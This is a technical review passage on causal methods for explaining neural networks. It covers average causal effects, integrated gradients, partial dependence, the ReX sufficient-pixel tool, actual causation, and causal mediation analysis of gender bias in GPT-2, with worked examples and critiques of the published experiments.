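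Chattopadhyay and colleagues compare this with integrated gradients, an attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input, averages each input's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by that input's total change. The method is still used in *H-Sets* (2026), which finds groups of pixels that jointly affect an image classifier, starting from the pixels with the highest integrated gradients scores.

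Suppose the model is f(a, b) = ab, the baseline is (2, 2) and the actual input is (3, 5). The gradient for a is b, which rises from 2 to 5 along the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages 3.5. Since a moves by 1, its attribution is 3.5. The gradient for b is a, which averages 2.5, and b moves by 3, so its attribution is 7.5. The attributions add up to 11, which is the difference between the output, 15, and the output at the baseline, 4.

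To calculate the average causal effect, suppose a and b are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. If a is set to 3, the mean output is 3 × 5 = 15. The mean output over all values of a is 5 × 5 = 25, so the effect of a = 3 is 15 − 25 = −10, whatever the value of b.

| Input (a, b) | Output | Integrated gradients for a | Integrated gradients for b | Average causal effect of a | Average causal effect of b |
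|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 15 | 3.5 | 7.5 | −10 | 0 |
| (3, 9) | 27 | 5.5 | 17.5 | −10 | 20 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use almost the same example, with 100 in place of 9, and call the result of integrated gradients misleading because the attribution to a changes while a and its baseline stay the same. But in a product, a matters more when b is large. Raising a from 3 to 4 adds 5 to the output when b is 5, and 9 when b is 9. A rejected applicant who asks what a low income did to their own score therefore wants an answer that depends on the rest of their application. The average causal effect is the better answer for a regulator who asks how a lender's model treats low incomes in general, since that question calls for an average over applicants.

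Averages can also hide an effect completely. If a and b range from −1 to 1 instead, the mean of ab is zero whatever the value of a, so every average causal effect is zero. Yet changing the sign of a reverses the sign of every output that isn't zero. The same cancellation made the xor drug look useless in a trial. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticize gradients for sometimes giving zero to inputs that matter and say their method avoids this, but it doesn't in this example.

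The effects also need not sum to the difference between the output and its average. For the input (3, 9) they sum to 10, but the output is only 2 above its average of 25. The missing −8 comes from the interaction between a and b, which belongs to neither input alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider this mismatch irrelevant for a causal measure, which is reasonable as long as nobody reads the effects as shares of the output. Their baseline has one clear advantage over a fixed one such as zero. If a developer adds a constant to every value of an input and adjusts the network to compensate, the baseline shifts by the same amount and the attributions don't change.

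### Calculating the effect

The obvious way to find the mean output under do(xᵢ = α) is to set xᵢ to α in every training case, run the network on each, and average the results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted something faster, because a full set of attributions repeats this for many values of every input. They use a second-order Taylor approximation, which predicts a function's values near a point from its slope and curvature there:

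E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here μ is the average input, with xᵢ replaced by α. Hⱼₖ is a second derivative, which measures how the effect of xⱼ on the output changes as xₖ changes. Cov(xⱼ, xₖ) is the covariance of the two inputs, or the variance when j and k are the same. The first derivatives do not appear because deviations from the mean average to zero. The means and covariances of the other inputs come from the training data, since the intervention does not affect them. The intervened input is fixed, so its variance and covariances are zero.

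For example, let y = ab², with a set to 3 and b again spread evenly from 0 to 10. At the average input, the output is 3 × 5² = 75, but the true mean is 100 because squaring gives large values of b more weight. The second term adds the missing 25, which is half the product of the second derivative with respect to b (2a = 6) and the variance of b (about 8.33).

To avoid repeating the calculation for every new case, Chattopadhyay and colleagues perform it for evenly spaced values of α and fit a polynomial to the results. They call this curve a causal regressor. A statistical procedure chooses the polynomial's degree to guard against overfitting and estimates the curve's uncertainty at each point, so that users know where to compute more values. Integrating the curve gives the baseline. Each pair of an input and an output has its own curve, which shows how the output responds, on average, across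 the input's range.

Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward. Some, such as a network that predicts a flight path second by second, also feed their outputs back in as inputs. Changing one input then changes later ones, so the assumption that inputs do not cause one another fails within the network, and a different procedure is needed. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the input to α in every training sequence, let the network generate what follows, and compute the means and covariances from those runs. To reduce computation, they estimate how many steps back an input can still affect the output and skip anything earlier.

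Large inputs cause another difficulty. Computing every second derivative takes about as many passes through the network as there are inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of pixels. But the formula needs only the sum of the derivatives weighted by the covariances. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split the covariances into separate directions of variation. For each direction v, they run the network at the average input and a tiny step ε to either side, which gives the curvature along v:

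[f(μ + εv) + f(μ − εv) − 2f(μ)] / ε².

Adding these up over all directions gives the required sum. On a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per calculation instead of 3.04. The fast and slow versions of the second-order term agreed almost perfectly. This confirms the shortcut but doesn't test the Taylor approximation, because neither version was compared with the average of actual runs. For digit images, the approximation starts from the average of all the training images, which is a grey blur unlike any of them.

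### Networks made of flat pieces

The Taylor approximation assumes that the network is smooth. Many networks are not, often because their neurons are ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. A network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so a plot of its output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Flat pieces have no curvature, so the second-order term is zero and the method returns f(μ), the output for one average case.

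Suppose y = max(0, a + b − 10), where both inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a is set to 4. At the average value of b, which is 5, the sum is −1, so the output is 0. The curvature there is also 0, so the estimated mean output is 0. But the output is positive whenever b exceeds 6, which happens in 40% of cases, and the true mean is 0.8. Classifiers usually pass their final scores through a smooth function that turns them into probabilities. This last step adds some curvature, but that curvature carries no information about where the creases are.

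Research on feature interactions has run into the same problem. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that earlier methods based on second derivatives could not detect any interaction in a ReLU network. After training, it replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, a similar function with a rounded corner. *SmoothHess* (2023) instead smooths the output of the whole network by averaging it over random changes to the input. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) and *H-Sets* also substitute smooth functions before taking second derivatives. A simpler solution for the average causal effect is to skip the Taylor approximation and average the network's outputs over actual runs.

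### Four experiments

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' first experiment used a ReLU network that identified three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. According to the causal regressors, small petals favour *setosa*, medium ones *versicolor* and large ones *virginica*. These curves match the flowers' measurements and the thresholds of a decision tree trained on the same data. But the tree is a different model, so its agreement does not establish what the network relies on. Rerunning the network with altered petal widths would have been a more direct check. The averages also include combinations of measurements that no iris has, such as very short, very wide petals, and the network's behaviour on those can affect the curves.

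The second experiment did include such a check. Chattopadhyay and colleagues generated sequences of at least ten numbers in two classes. The first three numbers were all close to 1 in one class and close to −1 in the other, and the remaining numbers were close to 0 in both. A very small recurrent network learned to tell the classes apart with 98.94% accuracy. On a test sequence, integrated gradients gave positive attributions to all three informative inputs, while the causal method gave 0.48 to the first, 0.72 to the second and nothing to the third.

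To find out which method was right, Chattopadhyay et al. replaced one input at a time with a random number close to 0 in a million test sequences. Replacing the first input changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none. They concluded that the network never used the third input, and that strong correlations between the inputs had caused integrated gradients to give the wrong result.

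The test supports the causal method's result for the third input, but less firmly than Chattopadhyay et al. suggest. The three inputs are nearly copies of one another, so when one is replaced, the network can usually classify the sequence correctly from the other two. That is why replacing even the first input changed only 0.2% of predictions. A network that used all three inputs as backups for one another could also lose any one without its predictions changing. Replacing two at a time would have shown whether this network did so. The method may also have ranked the first two inputs incorrectly. It rated the second higher, and replacing the second raised the average test error slightly more, but replacing the first changed 217 times as many predictions.

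The third experiment used flight recordings published by NASA. A recurrent network learned to predict how a flight continues, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked what determined its prediction of sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown. They compared a normal landing with one in which a slippery runway kept the pilot from braking in time. For the abnormal landing, the method showed strong effects from the plane's acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds. It showed no clear pattern for the normal landing. Integrated gradients produced similar maps for both landings.

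They write that this strongly agrees with the official report on the flight. However, the causes given in the report are the runway and the late braking, whereas acceleration, pitch and roll describe how a skidding plane moves. The network may well have predicted the skid from its early effects on the plane's motion. Comparing two flights by eye is also not enough to show that the method finds the causes of anomalies, even within the network.

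The last experiment comes closest to having a known answer. The researchers trained a network to generate images of handwritten digits from 20 inputs: ten switches that select the digit, and ten continuous numbers that the network could use for variations in style. They then measured the effect of each input on every pixel. Turning on the switch for a digit brightened the pixels where that digit's strokes lie. One of the continuous inputs rotated the digit and another changed its size, while the other eight had no visible effect. Images generated with different input settings showed the same effects.

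In this experiment the continuous inputs are independent by design, so the assumption that they do not cause one another holds. The researchers also averaged over sampled inputs directly instead of using the faster Taylor approximation, so the experiment supports the definition of the average causal effect but does not test the approximation. It is also an easy test of the definition, because the effect of the switch for 8 is the average generated 8 minus the average of the other nine digits, which was almost certain to look like an 8.

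### Older methods with the same formula

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced partial dependence, which shows how a model's average output varies with one feature. To compute it, one sets the feature to a value in every training case, leaves the other features as recorded, and averages the model's outputs. If inputs do not cause one another, this average equals E[y | do(xᵢ = α)]. A plot of the average causal effect is then a partial dependence plot moved up or down so that its average is zero. Partial dependence plots had given a global view of models for 18 years, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not cite Friedman, and they write that no other attribution method could give such a view of a network.

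Friedman did not present the plots as causal, but others had intervened on a model's inputs for explicitly causal reasons before Chattopadhyay et al. did. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), imagine a moving company whose software approves 20% of the women who apply. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated. When an analyst replaces every woman's entry for gender with a random one, the number of women approved stays the same, but doing this with lifting ability raises the number. So the software relies on lifting ability and not on gender, a finding that could decide a discrimination case. Correlations alone could not have shown this, because both inputs are correlated with the decision.

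Datta and colleagues also describe a weakness of changing one input at a time. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone or income alone makes no difference, even though both matter to the model. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature would change the prediction if replaced. They therefore change several inputs together and divide the joint effect among them, which raises other problems when the inputs depend on one another. The average causal effect instead averages over everyone's income, including that of the rich, so being young gets a negative effect in the example.

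They also show that sampling is cheap. For an output between 0 and 1, estimating an average to within ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ takes about

ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random runs. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 runs, however many inputs the model has and however large the dataset is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had rejected direct averaging partly because they expected it to be too noisy with many inputs. This formula shows that the number of inputs is not the problem, although the runs can still add up when there are many inputs and many values to test.

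The 2019 method still adds an explicit causal model of the network, a fast approximation and a treatment of recurrent networks. The last is probably the most important, because an ordinary partial dependence plot doesn't account for interventions that change later inputs.

### From the model to the world

Chattopadhyay and colleagues state that their aim is to find an input's influence on a learned function, not to discover which features cause which. They intervene on an entry in the input and take the causal graph from the network's design, and anyone can check the answer by running the network again. Applied to the fever model, their method would correctly find that fever raises the predicted probability of disease, but this would not imply that lowering a patient's fever cures the disease.

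Under stricter conditions, the same number does measure a real causal effect. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that partial dependence has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to calculate a causal effect from observational data. For the two to match, the model must predict well, none of the other features may be an effect of the feature in question, and together they must account for every non-causal connection between that feature and the outcome, such as a common cause. The fever model fails because the outcome causes the feature, and adding other features cannot remove that connection.

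Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston, with air pollution as the feature of interest. It seemed reasonable to assume that pollution does not cause the other recorded features, such as the number of rooms or the distance to the city centre. The plots suggested that prices barely respond to pollution until it reaches a fairly high level, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie left open whether pollution or some unrecorded feature causes the drop. The model can't be used to settle this, since a missing common cause would produce the same plot.

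Cheng and colleagues proved a related result for yes-or-no features. They measure the average change in the model's output when a feature switches from 0 to 1, which for such features is the standard average causal effect. They show that this average is non-zero for the direct causes of the outcome and for no other features, provided that no relevant variable is missing, no feature is an effect of the outcome, no effects happen to cancel, and the model has learned the true probabilities. The result is useful partly because it does not require a full causal graph. For example, a biologist may know that genes affect a protein, and not the reverse, without knowing how the genes affect one another.

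These results concern direct effects, but people often want to know the total effect. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, use the example of a model that predicts income from a person's family background, education and job. Family background affects education, and both affect the job. The 2019 method changes family background without changing education or job, so it misses most of the ways background affects income. The distinction matters for fairness because one might accept that background affects income through education, but object to a model that predicts lower incomes for people from poor families than for others with the same education and job.

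Their team, which includes a member of the 2019 team, adds connections between a network's inputs that follow a known causal graph. During training, the network also learns to predict each input from its causes. When someone intervenes on family background, the network updates education and job before computing income. It can also separate direct from indirect effects. To measure the direct effect, it changes the background but holds education and job at the values they would have had without the change. To measure the indirect effect, it keeps the background fixed and gives education and job the values they would have had after the change.

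Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which a variable W affects the outcome only through two other variables, Z and X. For W, the typical error in the estimated total effect fell from 0.09 with the 2019 method to 0.04 with the new one. For X, which affects no other input, the two methods had similar errors (0.11 and 0.10), and for Z the 2019 method was slightly better (0.04 against 0.05). On a protein dataset with a known causal graph, the average error fell from 0.71 to 0.22.

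The larger numbers may not be errors of the 2019 method. If a network's output does not depend on W once Z and X are given, reporting no effect of W is a faithful explanation of that network. The new method describes the world better because the graph gives it more information. In another test, on the fuel consumption of cars, the researchers drew the graph themselves, asked the language model GPT-3.5 to confirm each arrow, and calculated the "true" effects from that graph. The comparison therefore favoured the method that was given the graph, and it could not show whether the graph was right.

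The approach also assumes that the graph has no hidden confounders, and it requires training a new network, so it can't explain one that is already in use. Reddy and colleagues did make the older calculation faster. On simulated flights with several brake faults, it took 176 minutes for a recurrent network, or 91 with the 2019 shortcut for curvature. They reduced this to 3 minutes by reusing stored intervention results and approximating the curvature more roughly.

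### How rare causal explanations are

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, called the 2019 method the only existing method of causal attribution for black-box predictive models. They objected that it works only for neural networks and needs access to a network's internal structure. Their alternative treats each input like a medical treatment and estimates its effect from a sample of inputs and outputs, using statistical methods developed for observational studies. But the definition of the average causal effect applies to any model, and the shortcut for curvature needs only the network's outputs. Khademi and Honavar also assume that users can run the model on any input they like, so those users could intervene on the inputs directly.

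*Contrastive ACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the average causal effect to train an image classifier. The classifier is penalized when its features have different effects on the output for two pictures of the same class, or similar effects for pictures of different classes. This is meant to teach it to recognize a cow by its shape rather than by the grass behind it, so that it keeps working when the background changes.

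Reviews of the field suggest that such work was uncommon. For *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) searched four databases for peer-reviewed papers on both causality and explainable AI and ended up with 51. Many of these were arguments that explainable AI lacks a causal basis, not methods. The figure is probably too low, because the search required a phrase such as "explainable AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and the abstract by Chattopadhyay and colleagues contains no such phrase. Still, 51 is small for a field that, as Karimi notes, has enough highly cited surveys to justify a survey of surveys.

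The count also depends on what qualifies as causal. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a systematic review focused on biomedical imaging and sensing, found partial dependence plots in 6 of 44 applications that made predictions. If setting an input and averaging the output is a causal explanation of a model, those six studies contain one, even if it isn't labeled causal. Explanations that support causal claims about patients are much rarer because they also need to meet the conditions Zhao and Hastie describe.

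More recent papers describe growing interest but much the same obstacles. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) also calls the lack of causality a major limitation of current methods, but it divides up the literature just as Carloni and colleagues do, so it is hardly independent evidence. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that attributions based on association can at best suggest hypotheses. It adds that causal methods are still limited too, because they depend on experiments and on assumptions about confounders and measurement, both of which are hard to provide for deep networks with very many inputs.

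*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* reports that causal approaches are increasingly popular, but criticizes existing ones for assuming that no hidden confounders connect the features with the model's predictions, and for explaining images in terms of single pixels. The first assumption is harmless when the features are the model's complete input, because nothing else can affect the output. It becomes doubtful when an explanation refers to something a person would recognize in an image, such as a wing or a tumour, because whatever caused the wing to appear may also have changed other pixels that the model uses.

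## The pixels that cause an image classification

An average effect describes how a network generally responds to an input, but it does not explain why the network gave a particular photo its label. That question is about actual causation, the causes of a single event. Halpern and Pearl give the example of whether arson caused the forest fire of June 10, 2000, as opposed to whether arson tends to cause fires. Their theory underlies ReX, a tool that looks for parts of an image that are enough to produce its label.

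### Two matches and one fire

The simplest test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If the fire needs both matches, the test correctly counts each as a cause. But *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) explains that the test fails if one match is enough. The forest would still have burned if only one arsonist had been stopped, so the test counts neither match as a cause, even though nothing else started the fire.

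Halpern and Pearl originally asked whether the fire would have depended on each match in different circumstances. If the second arsonist had stayed at home, the forest would have burned only because of the first match, so the first match is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) uses Halpern's later revision of the definition, in which a cause is a smallest set of facts whose change would have prevented the event. When imagining the change, we may hold other facts as they actually were. Under this definition, the cause of the fire is the two matches together, and each match is part of that cause.

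Holding facts fixed matters when one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. Without her throw, the bottle would have shattered anyway. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. So her throw, rather than Billy's, is a cause of the shattering.

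Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* turns this yes-or-no notion into a number. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the event depended on this one. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. When one match is enough to burn the forest, each arsonist's degree of responsibility is 1/2.

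### How ReX searches an image

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) treats the classifier as a black box, which can be run but not looked inside. Its causal model has a yes-or-no variable for each pixel, recording whether the pixel is visible or masked (replaced by a fixed value). The output variable records whether the classifier still returns the original label. Every pixel has an arrow to the output, and no arrows connect the pixels to each other. An explanation is a set of pixels that produces the original label when everything else is masked, and that contains no smaller set that would do so.

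Finding an exact explanation is impractical because no known method can quickly confirm that a large set has no redundant pixels. ReX therefore looks for an approximate explanation. It starts by cutting the image into four rectangles at random.

Suppose a classifier labels a photo "bus", and the rectangles are A (top left), B (top right), C (bottom left) and D (bottom right). There are 15 ways to leave at least one rectangle visible. The result with all four visible is already known, so ReX runs the classifier on the other 14. Suppose the label is "bus" exactly when D is visible or A and C are both visible.

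| Part | Smallest sufficient set that needs it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A and C | 1/2 |
| B | None | 0 |
| C | A and C | 1/2 |
| D | D alone | 1 |

The score is 1 divided by the number of parts in the set. *You Only Explain Once* (Kelly, Chockler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a smallest set with five parts, each of which scores 1/5. B scores 0 because it is redundant in every combination that works.

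By default, ReX continues with the smallest sufficient combination, which here is D. It cuts D into four, keeps the rest of the image masked, and repeats the test. If the smallest combination had been A and C, it would have divided A while leaving C visible, then divided C while leaving A visible. It stops when a part has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same score. It spreads each part's score evenly over that part's pixels.

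The first partition is arbitrary and may split the part of the image that matters, so ReX repeats the process from 20 random partitions and averages the scores. It then reveals pixels on a blank background, highest score first, until the classifier returns "bus". The resulting set is always sufficient but may include a few unnecessary pixels. In a real photo of a bus partly hidden by a person, the rear tyre was enough by itself. The set around the front tyre also included a sliver of the rear one.

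These scores are not degrees of responsibility for the photo's label. When one match is enough to burn the forest, each arsonist is 1/2 responsible, but each match would score 1 because it suffices alone. When the fire needs both matches, each arsonist's responsibility is 1, but each match would score 1/2. (The pseudocode for ReX counts masked parts, as the older definition does, and would give A, C and D 1/2 each. The formal definition and the examples in the same paper use the size of the sufficient set.)

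Chockler and colleagues connect their scores to the theory by changing the event to be explained. They prove that masking a sufficient set of pixels is an actual cause of the fully masked image not getting the label, provided that a blank image does not get the label. This is a causal claim about the classifier, but it explains why a blank image lacks the label, whereas the user asked why a photo has it.

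### When the short definition matches the full one

Halpern's full definition of an explanation requires a minimal sufficient set, part of which must also belong to an actual cause of the event. Chockler and Halpern prove that a minimal sufficient set automatically meets the second requirement under four conditions: the pixels do not affect one another, every combination of pixel values is possible, only the pixels directly affect the output, and some change to the pixels would change the label.

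The proof starts from the smallest change to the image that would alter the label. This change must include at least one pixel from the explanation, because the label cannot change while all of the explanation's pixels stay the same. The changed pixels are an actual cause, so at least one pixel in the explanation is part of an actual cause.

The argument requires the explanation to guarantee the label in every image considered, but ReX tests it with all other pixels masked. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe the short definition as equivalent to the full one even when the images considered include every partly masked version of the photo. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give a counterexample. A small set of pixels from a photo of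 a ladybug was enough for the label "ladybug". Revealing 10 or 20 more pixels (the paper gives both figures) changed the label to "eft", a young newt, and revealing the whole photo changed it back. Kelly and Chockler therefore define a stronger kind of explanation, which must produce the label against a range of backgrounds, and prove that it matches the full definition.

### How much of the image is enough

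The 2026 evaluation compared ReX with up to eight other tools on three classifiers and four sets of photos. Most of the other tools only rank pixels, so Chockler and colleagues revealed pixels in each tool's order until the classifier gave the original label again. The table gives the average share of the image they had to reveal on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal layers, and LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the image.

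| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |

ReX took about six seconds per image, compared with four for Grad-CAM. Its pixel sets were the smallest throughout, but it is the only one of these tools designed to find small sufficient sets. Results were mixed when the pixels were compared with outlines people had drawn around the main object. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's pixels fell inside the outlines in one collection, twice Grad-CAM's share. In another, Grad-CAM did slightly better, with 67% to ReX's 62%.

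The researchers also added black patches to photos without changing their labels. With ResNet50, 97% of the pixels ReX selected lay outside the patches, compared with 85% to 92% for the other tools. About 92% of randomly chosen pixels would probably also lie outside the patches, since that was the figure for a tool whose sets covered two-thirds of the image.

ReX did worse on a common test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Chockler and colleagues reply that confidence falls slowly when a photo contains several sufficient sets of pixels, and they show a starfish photo with four. The reply is reasonable, but people also want to know whether the label depended on the removed pixels, and the test does measure that.

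Kelly and Chockler address this with necessary sets, which are sets of pixels that change the label when masked in an otherwise intact photo. They call a set complete if it is both sufficient and necessary. In a photo of a colobus monkey, the complete set centred on the muzzle, and masking it changed the label to "guenon", another kind of monkey. This helps to explain why the classifier chose "colobus" rather than "guenon". Miller found that people usually want this kind of contrast in an explanation.

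A small sufficient set leaves out much of what influences the output, so a complete set can be much larger. ResNet50 labelled one photo "washbasin" with 60% confidence. A tiny sufficient set restored the label with 4% confidence, just enough to beat every other label. A complete set gave 76%, and masking it changed the label to "toilet seat". Reproducing exactly 60% required 82% of the image, including pixels that lowered the confidence. Across three classifiers and three collections of photos, ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while complete sets that reproduced the original confidence averaged about 53%.

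In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) used ReX to compare 15 classifiers from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photos. The average sufficient set ranged from 5% of the image for a ConvNeXt model to 25% for an Inception model. They also compared the best model from each family on photos that all five labelled correctly. The average overlap between two models' sets was between 0.14 and 0.30, where 0 means no shared pixels and 1 means identical sets.

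When a classifier was wrong, its sufficient set was larger by an average of 2.6% of the image, after allowing for differences between models. Kelly and colleagues suggest treating a large set as a warning of a possible error, though they accept that such a small difference may have limited practical value.

### Scans with nothing to find

Sufficient sets do little to explain the label "no tumour". If a blank image also gets that label, the smallest sufficient set contains no pixels. Chockler and Halpern note that a tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so no region is an obvious place to start. One of their suggestions is to show a net of pixels that cannot belong to a tumour, spaced more closely than the width of the smallest tumour.

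In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) instead ask what would change a healthy-looking image's label to "diseased". Their program finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased and looks up the pixels that ReX identified as the explanation for that label. It then selects a small rectangle in the healthy-looking image and moves its pixel values step by step towards those in the explanation. If the label doesn't change, the program tries a larger rectangle.

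They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photos of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled healthy. Using complete sets, they changed the label for 85% of the scans and 67% of the skin photos within fixed limits on how different the image could look. Within tight limits, this beat two methods that use a separate neural network to generate a new image. On the skin photos, those methods succeeded more often when the limits were looser, but they altered the images much more.

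The altered pixels don't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this acceptable because they are auditing the classifier, and a medically meaningless change that produces the label "diseased" reveals a fault in it. The method depends on a varied collection of diseased images to draw from, and the team has not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

### Objections and replies

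Like the 2019 method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, ReX assumes that pixels do not cause one another. Chockler and colleagues defend this in the same way, by pointing out that covering a cat's ear leaves the pixels of its eye unchanged. This assumption is adequate for explaining the model, but Chockler and Halpern write that there may well be causal connections between pixels, and that good explanations will need to account for them.

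The 2023 paper on multiple explanations says the assumption fails for tabular data. But changing one entry in a table also leaves the others unchanged, so the same defence should work there, as long as the explanation is only about the model.

A set of pixels that suffices for a label when the rest of the image is blank might not suffice when the rest shows a beach. The ladybug's label changed even when the extra pixels came from the same photo. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow any background, including another picture, but their experiments set every masked pixel to 0.

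Images that are 95% blank are also unlike anything in a classifier's usual training data. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake accept this, but reply that the classifiers still give sensible labels and that the sets almost always at least overlap the object. They add that the size of a set seems to indicate how well a model handles such images. But that makes their comparison of models harder to interpret, because a small set might mean that a model needs little evidence to label an ordinary photo, or only that it works well on masked images.

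A photo may have many minimal sufficient sets, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the image. The theory predicts that there can be several, since Halpern and Pearl accept either arsonist as an explanation of the fire when one match is enough. But reporting only one set can mislead. For example, the low overlap between classifiers could arise partly because the same sets are sufficient for two models that rank them differently.

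Chockler, Kelly and Kroening built a version of ReX that finds several sets of pixels. In a photo that ResNet50 labelled "tennis racket", two of the sets included part of the racket and gave the label with about 23% confidence. A third showed part of the player's shorts and gave the label with 25% confidence. Most tools return a single explanation, so they could easily have missed the shorts. Covering the shorts in the full photo might not change the label, since the racket would still be visible. Covering only the racket and checking whether the label stays the same would be more revealing.

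## Causal experiments on a network's internal parts

Covering the racket would show whether a classifier responds to it, but not how the network gets from the pixels to the label. To find that out, researchers intervene on the numbers inside the network.

### Known wiring, unknown meaning

Causal experiments are unusually easy to run on a trained network. Its developers designed the causal graph, and anyone with a copy can record every internal value, change any of them, and run the rest of the network from there. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that a researcher can also run the same sentence through a network with and without a change, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. If the network involves no randomness, the change is the only difference between the two runs, so the unchanged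 run shows exactly what would have happened without it.

Knowing what the values mean is a separate problem. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists with this kind of access to a brain, and cite decades of arguments that such scientists would still be far from understanding thought. One of their examples is a small network that checks whether two numbers, a and b, are equal. One neuron computes max(0, a − b) and another computes max(0, b − a). Neither neuron represents equality by itself, but their values match exactly when a = b, so the pair carries that information. This is easy to see from two short equations, but hard to see in a network with billions of them.

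Karimi describes research on networks' internal mechanisms as a successful case of exact causal discovery. This description is generous, since the developers already knew the graph. Karimi adds that the harder task is to group billions of low-level parts into a few variables that people can understand.

### Gender in a language model

Vig and colleagues studied which parts of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next word of a text, carry gender stereotypes from the input to the prediction. They used causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects, as in the earlier example of family background and income. An indirect effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator.

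After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio:

13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

Any neuron can serve as the mediator. To measure its indirect effect, the researchers keep "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it has when the sentence contains "man" instead. To measure the direct effect, they change the word to "man" but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value. If the ratio is 0.28 in the first run and 12.6 in the second, the indirect effect is 0.28 / 0.14 − 1 = 1 and the direct effect is 12.6 / 0.14 − 1 = 89. The two need not add up to the total effect, because a neuron's influence can depend on the activity of the rest of the network.

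The researchers used 2,873 sentences, built from 17 templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, changing 4% of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. The neurons' separate indirect effects added up to only 4.0, while changing all of them at once had an effect of 112.3, so experiments on one neuron at a time would have missed most of the combined effect.

Vig and colleagues also tested attention heads, the components that control how much the network draws on each earlier word. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". Changing 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect.

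A copy of the small model with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12 on the profession sentences, so training must have produced most of the effect. But the total effect reflects ordinary grammar as well as stereotypes. A model without stereotypes would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities after "nurse", a ratio of 1. If it still gave a ratio of 13.1 after "man", as it should, its total effect would be 12.1. So some of the neurons that contribute to the effect may handle grammatical gender in general, and removing them to reduce bias could damage the model's grammar.

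### Testing an algorithm against a network

Mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a part of a network, but does not identify what that part computes. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might implement and matches each of the algorithm's variables with a group of neurons. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

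Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers, stores their sum at a particular location, and then adds the third. They test this in three steps.

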